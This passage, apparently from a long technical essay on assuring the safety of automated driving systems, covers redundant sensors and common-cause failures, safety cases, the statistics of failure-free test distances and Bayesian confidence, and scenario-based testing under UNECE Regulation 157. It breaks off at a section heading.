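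Berger and Törner (2024), of the University of Gothenburg and Volvo Cars, also point out that STPA assumes conditions that do not fully hold in the car industry, because car makers spread development over several organisations and levels of design. The supplier that writes the camera software may never see the control structure of the whole car. ISO 21448 suggests using STPA to find triggering conditions, although Leveson did not develop it for that purpose. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF Terminology Mapping and Methodological Extension* notes that STPA gives no guidance on how to specify scenarios. An analysis will produce "does not brake for a stationary vehicle", but somebody still has to think of the circumstances in which that could happen, such as a pale trailer in low sun.

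### Two sensors instead of one

The obvious remedy for a camera that misses lorries is to add a second sensor. If the car relies on the camera alone, the camera's weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour, which ISO calls a single-point insufficiency. If a second sensor would also have to miss the lorry, the weakness becomes a multiple-point insufficiency. How much the second sensor helps depends on how often both sensors fail together.

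Take two channels, each a sensor with its own software, and suppose each fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour. If the failures are independent, one can multiply. Both channels fail in the same hour with a probability of 1 in 100 million, which happens to match the strictest hardware target in ISO 26262. Now suppose that 1% of the failures have a cause that strikes both channels at once. Then

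joint failure rate ≈ 1% × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million per hour

That is 100 times worse, and the independent failures hardly matter any more.

| Share of failures that strike both channels | Both channels fail about once in |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

Making each channel ten times more reliable would improve the combined reliability a hundredfold if the channels failed independently, but only tenfold if 1% of failures are shared. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is also valid only if someone notices when one channel has failed, because a car whose radar broke unnoticed last week has only one working channel.

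For broken parts, engineers can look for shared causes in the wiring diagram, such as a common power supply, and separate them. Shared causes of misperception are harder to remove because many of them are outside the car. Fog lowers the contrast in every camera's picture, and low sun shines into all the cameras that face it. Two cameras behind the same windscreen look through the same dirt. (NHTSA has investigated how Tesla's system copes with glare and fog.)

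Two channels can fail together more often than their overall failure rates suggest, even if neither influences the other. Suppose each of two cameras misses one stationary lorry in 10,000 overall, but all the misses occur in the 1% of driving that takes place in low sun. In low sun, each camera then misses one lorry in 100. Even if their errors there are independent, both cameras miss one lorry in 10,000 in low sun, or one in a million over all driving. Multiplying the overall rates would have given one in 100 million. For a driver deciding whether to read while heading into the sunset, the relevant figure is one in 10,000.

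Shared training data has a similar effect. If two neural networks learn to recognise lorries from the same labelled pictures, and hardly any of those pictures show overturned lorries, both networks are likely to do badly on an overturned lorry. This can happen even if different teams wrote the software, it runs on different computers, and a diagram of the system shows the networks as completely separate channels.

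A radar complements a camera better than a second camera does, because fog and glare affect it much less. But bridges, signs and barriers also return radar echoes, and designers have often made the software disregard stationary objects so that the car does not brake for them. In such a design, the radar helps least in detecting objects like a stationary lorry.

The designers must also decide what the car does when the channels disagree, and a maker can truthfully advertise two sensors whichever rule they choose. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a lorry, both have to miss it before the car fails to brake, but the false alarms of both channels add up. Braking for nothing is also a hazard. Betschinske and colleagues analyse an emergency braking system whose false alarms can cause rear-end collisions. If the car brakes only when both channels agree, false alarms become rare,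 but the car fails to brake if either channel misses the lorry. With the figures above, and independent failures, the chance of that is about 2 in 10,000 per hour, twice as high as with a single channel.

### Joining the analyses into a safety case

A safety case ties the analyses together. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, organises the whole evaluation around one, and ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems that a maker can use to build one. At the top is a claim about the system, which rests on narrower claims, and these rest on evidence. For the lorry, part of it might look like this:

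- **The system avoids stationary vehicles on motorways at least as well as a careful driver.**
  - It still brakes after a fault in the camera. *Evidence: the ISO 26262 analysis, and tests in which engineers disconnect or freeze the camera.*
  - It recognises stationary vehicles early enough. *Evidence: the list of triggering conditions from the ISO 21448 analysis, and test results for each.*
  - The camera and the radar rarely miss the same vehicle. *Evidence: an analysis of shared causes, and recorded drives that show how often both missed.*
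  - It requests a takeover early enough when glare is coming. *Evidence: tests of the glare detection, and experiments on drivers.*

Much of the value of laying out an argument like this is that it becomes easier to challenge. A reviewer can ask whether the recorded drives include low sun, or whether the results come from the software version the maker wants to sell. The argument can also include the driver. Monkhouse developed a pattern for safety cases in which the driver and the system share control, and evaluated it in case studies ranging from driver assistance to highly automated driving.

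A safety case can still mislead, because the people who write it usually work for the company that wants to sell the car and are looking for evidence that it is safe. A careful analysis in one branch of the case can also make readers trust a weak assumption in another, such as the assumption that drivers will always take over within ten seconds.

The hardest problem is the hazard that nobody imagined. The safety case has no branch for it, so a reviewer who checks every claim against its evidence will find no gap. A safety case for Tesla's crash warning could have shown thoroughly that the system detected vehicles and still not mentioned crash cushions. Guidewords and the four types of unsafe control action help because they make people ask questions they would otherwise skip, but people still have to find the answers. ISO 21448 deals with this by requiring makers to evaluate unknown scenarios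 as well, and the methods it recommends include exploring real roads and long-term testing with a fleet.

There is disagreement about how much of the argument should rest on such driving. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a current Level 2 system. They observe that if makers calculated the test distance for higher levels as they do for Level 2, it would be too long to drive. That explains the suggestion, but the missing evidence is still needed. If the driver stops supervising and the amount of test driving stays the same, the design analysis has to provide more of the evidence.

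Analysing the design can supply some of the evidence. A reviewer can trace the missed lorry through the documents and check that the design includes a way to handle it, such as a second sensor, a lower speed or a takeover request before the glare. This can expose a serious mistake cheaply, such as a radar filter that discards the objects the camera misses. But a reviewer cannot tell from the documents how often these measures work. The 60 metres, the 1% of driving in low sun and the one miss in 100 in the calculations above are assumptions, and a maker would have to measure the real values. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing test driving on real roads and found none that could fully replace it.

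## How much failure-free driving supports a claim

The most direct way to measure an error rate is to drive the car and count its errors, but a good system may finish the test without making any. Suppose a maker claims that its system makes fewer than one dangerous error per 10 million km, at 95% confidence. Test drivers supervise the cars for 10 million km and never have to correct a dangerous error. This result supports the claim, but not at 95% confidence, because a system that averages one error per 10 million km would drive that distance without an error 37% of the time.

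### The zero-failure rule

The 37% comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any particular number of events when they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If a system makes λ errors per kilometre and drives d kilometres, then

probability of no errors = e^(−λd)

Here λd is 1, and e^(−1) is 0.37. For 95% confidence, the maker needs a distance so long that a system at the limit would get through it without an error only 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for the distance gives

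distance needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

To support its claim with 95% confidence, the maker has to drive three times the claimed distance per error without an error, since −ln(0.05) is 3.0. For a claim of one error per 10 million km, that is 30 million km. A hundred test cars, each driving eight hours a day at 90 km/h, would need about 14 months. According to Betschinske and colleagues, who apply the same formula to automatic emergency braking, it also appears in ISO 21448.

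The factor is 4.6 at 99% confidence but only 0.7 at 50%, a level that car makers sometimes use for components. At 50%, a system exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

Good systems can also fail under this rule. A system that makes errors half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing the 30 million km without an error, and one that makes them a tenth as often has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must make errors 58 times less often than the limit allows.

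### What one failure does

A maker can plan from the start to tolerate one error. The probability of seeing at most one is e^(−λd) × (1 + λd), which falls to 5% when λd is 4.7. This raises the required distance from 30 million to 47 million km but makes a good system more likely to pass.

| Errors the plan allows | Factor at 95% confidence | Distance to show fewer than one error per 10 million km | Chance that a system twice as good passes |
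| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 30 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 47 million km | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 63 million km | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 105 million km | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 170 million km | 77% |

The maker has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose it plans for no errors, sees one after 20 million km and decides to continue to 47 million. A system exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the maker could keep extending the test after every error, such a system would eventually pass. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extensions. A maker that sees more errors than it planned for has failed the test and must start a new one, if necessary with a modified system. They also review ten ways of reducing test driving, including sequential tests, which set out in advance when to stop and when to continue.

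### How far to drive to compare deaths

Most rules compare an automated system with human drivers, and the comparison that matters most to the public is deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to make it. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule,

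3.0 / (1.09 / 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles, or 442 million km

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial and use the binomial distribution, but for such rare events the result is the same. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the required distance, and they would have to do it without a fatal crash.

That distance would show only that the death rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. Statistically, this takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. The last of their three questions was how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If H is the human rate and R the lower rate of the system, the distance is

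distance = R × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − R))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so demonstrating a small improvement takes an extremely large number of miles. If the system is 20% better than human drivers, the required distance is 11 billion miles. If it is 5% better, the distance is 215 billion miles, and the hundred cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive it. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the 11 billion to 5 billion, but then the test would miss a real 20% improvement half the time.

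| Distance needed at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| To show a rate 20% lower (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

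The British and UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a careful driver, which is easier to show than being safer. Kalra and Paddock mention a test of this kind, in which the maker only has to show that the system is not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. With a margin of 10%, a system that is actually 20% better would still need about 5 billion miles of driving to pass.

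Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers all US roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, so it is too lenient for an eyes-off motorway system. A stricter benchmark would require longer failure-free distances. The human rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treat this rate as exactly known, which, if anything, makes their distances too short.

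In Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers use other measures. The regulation does not cover eyes-off cars that rely on a driver to take over, but the target is a useful comparison. A fleet would have to operate for 30 million hours without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it meets this target.

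The distance needed to support a target set per hour depends on speed. At 100 km/h, 10 million hours is a billion km, so the fleet would have to drive 3 billion km. At 50 km/h it would have to drive only 1.5 billion km, because the target then allows twice as many deaths per kilometre. The US rate in 2013 was one death per 148 million km, so the European target is nearly seven times stricter at 100 km/h.

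### The same problem in aviation

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Their regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be so rare that none would be expected in the life of an aircraft type, which means a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

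In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli (*The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*) and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (*Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*) argued that nobody could establish such a rate for software before an aircraft entered service. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini summarise the argument in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). Engineers could not convincingly show that complex software had no faults, so they would have to show statistically that the remaining faults rarely caused a catastrophe. This would take more testing than was feasible.

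Redundant software does not remove the difficulty. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, engineers can verify each rate with 30,000 hours of testing. If their failures were independent, both channels would fail together less than once in 100 million hours, but engineers would have to run them together for 300 million hours to show this rate by testing. Butler and Finelli made this objection to software programmed by separate teams.

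Western aviation regulators responded by requiring software makers to show that they followed good development practice, much as under ISO 26262, instead of requiring a statistical demonstration. The British nuclear regulator asks for good practice and for independent evidence that includes statistical testing. This is feasible because each protection system in a nuclear plant is one of several layers, so it doesn't need an extremely low failure rate. In an eyes-off car, the software that recognises obstacles has fewer layers behind it, and a driver who is reading isn't one of them.

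### Counting dangerous errors instead of deaths

A maker can compare crash rates instead of waiting for deaths, because the table above shows that crashes are frequent enough, at least for a large fleet. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because an automated system may crash in different ways from people. It might avoid nearly all the minor bumps in traffic queues and still occasionally accelerate into a barrier.

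ISO 21448 offers a way to work backwards from harm to errors, which Betschinske and colleagues describe. The maker starts with an acceptable rate of harm and divides it by the probabilities that an error leads to that harm. For deaths from dangerous errors this becomes

acceptable error rate = acceptable death rate / (share of errors nobody corrects × deaths per resulting crash)

This example assumes that one death per billion kilometres is acceptable and that one in 50 crashes caused by uncorrected errors kills someone. If supervising drivers miss one dangerous error in a hundred, the system may make one such error per 200,000 km, which the maker can verify with 600,000 km of error-free driving. If the driver is reading and nobody corrects the errors, the system may make only one per 20 million km, and the maker has to drive 60 million km without an error, a hundred times as far.

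Sixty million kilometres is still a lot of driving, but it is a fiftieth of the 3 billion that a count of deaths would require. This reduction depends on the one-in-50 share, and a maker that takes that share from crashes between human drivers is assuming that its system crashes at similar speeds and into similar things. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Putze that makes the related point that a system influences the situations it gets into when it drives continuously.

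Engineers can also divide the error rate itself. A car can only miss a stationary lorry if there is one, so

rate of missed lorries = rate of encounters × probability of a miss per encounter

Suppose the maker has shown that its cars meet a stationary vehicle at most once per 2,000 km. To keep misses below one per 20 million km, the camera may then miss at most one vehicle in 10,000. The maker must split the permitted 5% of doubt between the two estimates, and with 2.5% for each it needs 37,000 encounters without a miss. Collecting these on the road would take 74 million km, more than the 60 million needed for a direct count. The method is useful only if the maker can collect encounters faster than by ordinary driving, for example from recordings of earlier cars, and can show that they resemble the ones its cars will have.

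### Starting from a prior belief

The calculations so far ignore everything the maker learned before the test. If a car passes the zero-failure test at 95% confidence, a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, but this does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Bayesian inference gives a probability for the claim itself, but it needs a prior belief, which it updates with the test results.

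A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly any engineer could justify one. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, even if it was chosen only because it makes the mathematics easy.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs much less than a complete prior. The assessor states only how probable it is that the system meets an engineering goal, for example "90% that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers", and a lower limit on any real car's failure rate. Many complete priors fit those statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

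For a failure-free test, the worst case is simple. If the system meets the goal, it only just does so. If it misses the goal, its rate is just above the claimed limit, where it is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. For 95% confidence the distance is then

distance = ln(19 × (1 − prior) / prior) / (claimed rate − goal rate)

where the 19 comes from 95% divided by 5%. The table applies this to the claim that a car causes no more deaths than human drivers, with a goal a hundred times lower.

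| Prior belief that the system meets the goal | Distance without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million miles |
| 50% | 273 million miles |
| 90% | 69 million miles |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues report the 10% and 90% results, and the others follow from the same formula. With a prior of 50%, the required distance is almost the same as under the zero-failure rule. With a prior of 90%, it falls by three quarters. With a prior of 95%, no test driving is needed because the assessor is already confident enough. These reductions come from what the assessor believed before the test, so they are justified only as far as the evidence supports that belief.

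The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves open, but its result is wrong if the assessor's stated belief is wrong. Suppose an assessor states a belief of 90% when the evidence justified only 50%. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor would report 95% confidence, but the correct figure would be 68%, or 19% if the evidence had justified only 10%.

The assessor's belief must also be about a failure rate well below the one claimed. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is 10% safer than human drivers, rather than a hundred times safer, needs 685 million failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim. No amount of failure-free driving will support a rate lower than the one in the assessor's belief, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

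The method requires far more driving if deaths occur during the test. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles requires 79 billion miles with the 90% prior. A standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 6.4 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from simulation and from simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such a subsystem might bring the car to a safe stop whenever the main software fails. This is plausible for a slow vehicle in a factory, but in an eyes-off car at 130 km/h the subsystem would have to detect the stationary lorry that the main software missed, which isn't a simple task. Few design analyses could justify 90% confidence that a new car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and Zhao and colleagues accept that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation.

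### Releasing a few cars first

Makers often release a few cars, watch them for a while and then release more. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping confidence, and they calculate how quickly the fleet may grow. They ask how likely the fleet is to get through a limited future period without a mishap, such as a crash that the automated system causes, rather than trying to establish a failure rate for all time.

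The assessor starts with some degree of belief that the system is free of dangerous design faults, or so nearly free that any that remain don't matter over the period. If that starting belief is 92%, any amount of mishap-free operation supports 95% confidence in five times as much again. A fixed pilot fleet that runs for two months without a mishap can therefore continue for another ten. For 95% confidence in only as much operation as the fleet has already completed, a starting belief of 82% is enough. For a hundred times as much, it has to be almost 95%. As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, most of the confidence in a prediction far beyond the observed operation has to come from earlier evidence.

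A growing fleet drives its allowed distance sooner. If the maker adds cars at a constant rate, a year without mishaps covers only about the next 17 months, although the distance allowed is still five times the distance driven. Five years without mishaps cover the next 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the maker then doubles production.

Bishop and colleagues also work through an early test of cars for public roads. The assessor is 80% sure that the system causes at most one accident per 100 million km and wants to be 90% confident that the trial will be free of mishaps. One car runs for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month, each covering 10,000 km a month. After these 13 car-months, the nine cars may continue for another 4.3 months.

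By then the fleet has driven 130,000 km, which is very weak evidence about the accident rate. A system that crashed once per million kilometres would have had an 88% chance of driving that far without a crash. It would also have a 68% chance of having no crashes in the next 4.3 months. The maker can be fairly sure that the trial will end well without knowing whether the system is safe enough for 100,000 cars. That is useful for limiting the harm in an early release, but other road users are also subjects in the trial.

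A maker that wants to use the record of early hands-off cars to support a later eyes-off release has to count the dangerous errors that drivers corrected as well as the mishaps. In privately owned cars, it would have to separate those corrections from all the times drivers took the wheel for another reason.

A single accident destroys the confidence built up this way. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable in the early stages, since an accident in the first 100,000 km would be alarming if the target is one per 100 million km. It becomes a problem later, because after the fleet has driven 70 million km, a system that exactly meets the target has a 50% chance of having had an accident, and their method cannot distinguish this system from a worse one that had been lucky.

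### What an update does to old kilometres

The zero-failure rule assumes a constant failure rate. A software update can change that rate, so strictly, the count of failure-free kilometres restarts at zero after each update. If a test fleet covers 20 million km between updates, its driving can never support a claim better than one dangerous error per 6.7 million km for the current version, even if the programme runs for ten years.

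Makers would like to count the kilometres driven by the old version as well, arguing that the new version is at least as good. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more driving the new version needs, depending on how certain the assessor is that this is true. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. The new version needs no further driving if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, but it needs 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% certain and 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain.

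The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch because the assessor's starting point is weaker. The assessor was 90% sure that the old version met the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the design analysis also supports 90% confidence in the new version, the maker might do better to start again from scratch. In either case, a maker that updates often has to show that each update is harmless, and a small doubt about that adds millions of miles to the driving required.

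A long record of improvement is not enough to support such a claim. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight statistical models to 51 months of reports from Waymo, which tests self-driving cars in California. The reports contained 528 disengagements, when control passed from the system to the test driver. The models disagreed at first, with some systematically too optimistic and others too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected for these past errors, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

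Such a forecast helps in planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues advise against using it to decide whether a car is safe. The models extend a trend across many software versions, and any single update can break that trend. If the latest update makes the software worse, the forecast stays the same until failures start, and an eyes-off driver would be relying on that software in the meantime.

### Kilometres that count for less

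Even if the software doesn't change, the test driving has to resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose a maker has driven 30 million km without a dangerous error, 5% of it in rain. That supports a claim of fewer than one dangerous error per 10 million km overall. But only 1.5 million km were in rain, so for a driver who wants to read while the car drives in rain, the test supports a claim of fewer than one per 500,000 km, which is 20 times weaker.

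Bishop and colleagues give the example of a maker that uses summer tests to predict winter performance. They also note that a single test car can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive. Zhao and colleagues also apply their calculation for updates to a move to a new city. With 99% certainty that the new roads are no more dangerous for the system, the car again needs 19 million more miles. With 80% certainty, it needs 170 million.

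Using the Poisson distribution also means assuming that errors occur independently. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation if mishaps are rare, but it is less convincing when one cause can produce errors in many cars. If a motorway authority repaints a junction in an unusual way, every car with the same software may swerve there on the same day. Suppose dangerous errors come in groups of four. A system that averages one error per 10 million km then has one group per 40 million km, so an error-free run becomes much more likely. To support the same claimed average, the maker would have to drive 120 million km without an error instead of 30 million.

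Repeated driving on the same roads causes a similar problem. Test cars that drive thirty million kilometres on a 300 km route pass each junction 100,000 times, which gives excellent evidence about those junctions but very little about the rest of the network. At Mountain View, the car appears to have erred at one particular place, and test cars that never took that exit could have driven any distance without revealing the error.

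Finally, the maker can count only the errors that someone records. If test drivers and data loggers catch 80% of the dangerous errors, the error rate that a clean record supports is 25% higher than the formula suggests. If they catch half, the maker has to drive twice as far to support the same claim. The unrecorded errors may also be the most worrying. For example, a car that drifts towards a barrier and recovers by chance may leave no trace in a log of interventions.

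Records can also be misleading when they contain every failure but too little detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Before seeing any data, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor fails less than about once in 9 billion decisions. As long as the monitor doesn't fail, it makes no difference whether the log would have distinguished false alarms from missed dangers.

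After one failure, it matters a great deal whether the log records the type of failure. If the log records only "failure", the assessor's confidence drops, but further failure-free operation can restore it. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, then under one set of assumptions the worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no finite amount of further operation can restore it. Under those assumptions, the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure probability. A monitor good enough to meet the goal might therefore miss dangers occasionally but never raise a false alarm. If so, one false alarm proves that the monitor is not good enough.

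Nobody is likely to hold such an extreme view, and Salako and Muhammad do not recommend it. An assessor who can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure avoids the collapse to zero. But the example shows that the same event can lead to more confidence when the log is vaguer, even with a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad warn that claims based on such logs can be "dangerously optimistic". For an eyes-off car, each type of failure needs its own count, because missing a lorry and braking needlessly are different dangers.

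Engineers also have to decide which type of failure occurred. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it may have prevented one or braked for no reason. To judge which, the engineers usually replay the recorded data in a simulation without the braking. Their error count then depends on how well the simulation predicts what the car and the people around it would have done.

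## Scenario tests and simulation

In a road test, a car may drive for days before another car cuts in dangerously close, so a maker that waits for such events needs the enormous distances calculated above. On a test track or in a simulator, engineers can create the event deliberately and repeat it with a slightly smaller gap. They see far more dangerous situations per day this way, but they don't learn how often those situations occur on the road.

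In a cut-in, another car moves into the lane just ahead. For example, an eyes-off car is driving at 60 km/h in dense motorway traffic when a car in the next lane, driving at 40 km/h, moves over 11 metres in front of it. If nobody brakes, the cars collide two seconds later. A driver who is reading can't help in that time, so the system has to deal with the cut-in alone.

### From a description to a test case

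*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of detail for a test scenario. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "another car cuts in", and an abstract scenario puts that description into machine-readable form. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. Engineers can run only a concrete scenario, which fixes every value, such as a gap of 11 metres and a speed difference of 20 km/h.

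A concrete scenario needs a value for each of many parameters. An annex to UNECE Regulation 157 lists the number and width of the lanes, the gradient, the road surface, the lane markings, the light, the weather, the starting positions and speeds of the cars, and how fast the other car moves sideways. Ten parameters with ten possible values each give ten billion concrete scenarios, so engineers have to choose which ones to run.

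On a track, the other car can be a dummy on a robotic platform low enough for the tested car to drive over. The testers let the tested car settle at its own speed. Satellite positioning on both vehicles then lets the platform start its manoeuvre at the chosen gap and speed difference. The brakes, tyres and sensors are real, but each run takes time to set up, and testers cannot produce low sun on demand.

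Simulation is faster than physical testing. The simplest kind plays a recorded drive to the software. UNECE calls this open-loop testing because the software's actions don't change the recording. Engineers can use it to check whether the software recognises a car cutting in, but to find out whether the cars would collide, they need a simulation in which braking changes the gap between them. They can also put a real car on an empty track and simulate only the traffic around it.

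### The careful driver in Regulation 157

No system can avoid a collision every time another car cuts in, because that car may enter the lane only one metre ahead. UNECE therefore uses a simulated "competent and careful" human driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. The system must avoid any collision that this driver could avoid. Failing to avoid the others is not a breach, although UNECE expects that systems will avoid some of them too.

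The annex offers two models of such a driver as guidance. In the first, the driver can only brake, and reacts as follows.

| Step | Value in the first model |
| --- | --- |
| The other car counts as cutting in | When its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| The driver perceives the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| The driver starts to brake | 0.75 seconds later |
| Braking builds up to full strength | 0.6 seconds |
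| Full braking | 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared |

UNECE treats a cut-in as dangerous if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds, which is just true of this one. Suppose the gap is 11 metres at the moment the other car's centre passes the 0.375-metre limit, and the other car keeps its speed. The difference of 20 km/h is 5.56 metres per second, so the distance the driver needs is

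5.56 × (0.4 + 0.75) + 2.9 + 0.7 ≈ 10.0 metres

The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the brakes act, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up and by 0.7 metres under full braking, until both cars are equally fast. This total of 10.0 metres leaves the driver one metre to spare, so the cut-in is preventable. With a gap of 8 metres, the driver would hit the other car at a speed difference of about 18 km/h, making the cut-in unpreventable. The gap needed to avoid a collision falls from 10.0 metres to 4.4 metres if the initial speed difference is only 10 km/h, and rises to 16.5 metres if it is 30 km/h.

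The driver's delay accounts for nearly two thirds of the 10 metres. A system that started braking after 0.3 seconds would need only 5.3 metres and would easily avoid a collision in the 8-metre cut-in, so this driver is not a demanding standard for a fast computer with working sensors.

The second driver anticipates the cut-in, reacting as soon as the other car is moving sideways on a course that could lead to a collision and the gap is too short for the speeds. Braking starts 0.75 seconds later, at up to 4 metres per second squared if that is enough and up to 6 if it isn't. If the other car moves sideways at a steady 1 metre per second, the second driver brakes 0.75 seconds after the movement begins and the first driver after 1.5 seconds. By braking earlier, the second driver comfortably avoids a collision in the 8-metre cut-in, so that collision counts as preventable under the second model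 but not under the first.

Neither model closely matches real drivers. Researchers substituted the models for the human drivers in 38 recorded cut-in near-crashes. One model crashed in three that the humans had avoided, and the other braked much earlier than the humans did. A maker that tests its system against the more lenient model therefore has weaker evidence than the phrase "competent and careful" suggests.

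Passing a scenario test means that the system avoided a collision with one particular set of values. Passing across a fine grid of preventable cut-ins is good evidence that the system brakes at least as well as the modelled driver. But the modelled driver perceives the other car every time, in 0.4 seconds. A camera might miss one pale trailer in a hundred, and a handful of passed runs would probably not reveal it. The model determines which collisions the system has to avoid, but the maker still has to find out how often the system fails to avoid them.

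The annex covers two other situations. In one, the car ahead brakes suddenly. In the other, it swerves out of the lane and may reveal a stationary vehicle, such as the broken-down lorry from the design analysis. According to UNECE's data sheets, which illustrate speeds up to 60 km/h, a driver following two seconds behind can avoid a collision in both.

These fixed numbers may become less important. For the new regulation on automated driving systems, a proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept, and no approach would be preferred over another. A proposal in UNECE's *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from the older regulation if they have approval under the new one. Two manufacturers might then define the careful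 driver differently, and an authority would have to compare their definitions before it could compare their cars.

### Making a rare event common

A simulator can run day and night, but rare events are still expensive. Suppose a system collides in one simulated trip in a million, and the maker wants to estimate that rate to within 10%. For rare events,

relative error ≈ 1 / √(number of events seen)

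The maker has to see about 100 collisions, which takes 100 million trips. (The 10% here is one standard error, which about a third of such estimates will exceed. For 95% confidence, the number of trips nearly quadruples.)

Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers make dangerous events more frequent in the simulation than on the road, and then count each result for less. The weight of a run is

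weight = probability of the run in real traffic / probability of the run in the simulation

If one real cut-in in 1,000 has a gap under 11 metres, and the simulator gives half of its cut-ins such a gap, each of those runs counts as 0.002 of a run. Now suppose the engineers raise the frequency of collisions from one trip in a million to one in ten, and every trip with a collision has the ideal weight of 1/100,000. The number of trips needed for an error of 10% is then

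(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1²) = 900

In practice the weights are never ideal. A simulated trip contains thousands of small decisions by other drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights manageable by changing the behaviour of one vehicle at a time. At each moment, the software identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each manoeuvre that vehicle could make, it multiplies how often real drivers make it by the chance that it would lead to a collision. It then makes the manoeuvres with the highest products more likely, while the other vehicles drive normally.

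To estimate the chance of a collision, the software needs to predict how the tested car will react. The researchers treat that car as a black box, so they base the prediction on a model of a human driver. This works for dangers common to human and automated drivers, such as a short gap. But the sampling does not favour situations that a human would find easy, even if the tested software fails in them. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing ordinary behaviour into the sampling, but such a failure then turns up only about as often as in ordinary simulation.

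The estimate can be badly wrong if the sampling leaves out a kind of event. Suppose a system collides in two trips in a million, once because of a short cut-in and once because it fails to detect a pale trailer in low sun. If the simulator produces plenty of cut-ins but never a trailer in low sun, 900 trips will give an estimate of one in a million, with an estimated error of 10%. The true rate is twice as high, but the results give no sign of this. If the sampling produces the trailer less often than real traffic does, the estimate will usually be too low, then jump when one heavily weighted collision occurs.

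If the traffic model leaves out an event, changing how scenarios are sampled can't help, and the model will leave out any hazard that nobody imagined.

### The Behavioral Safety Assessment

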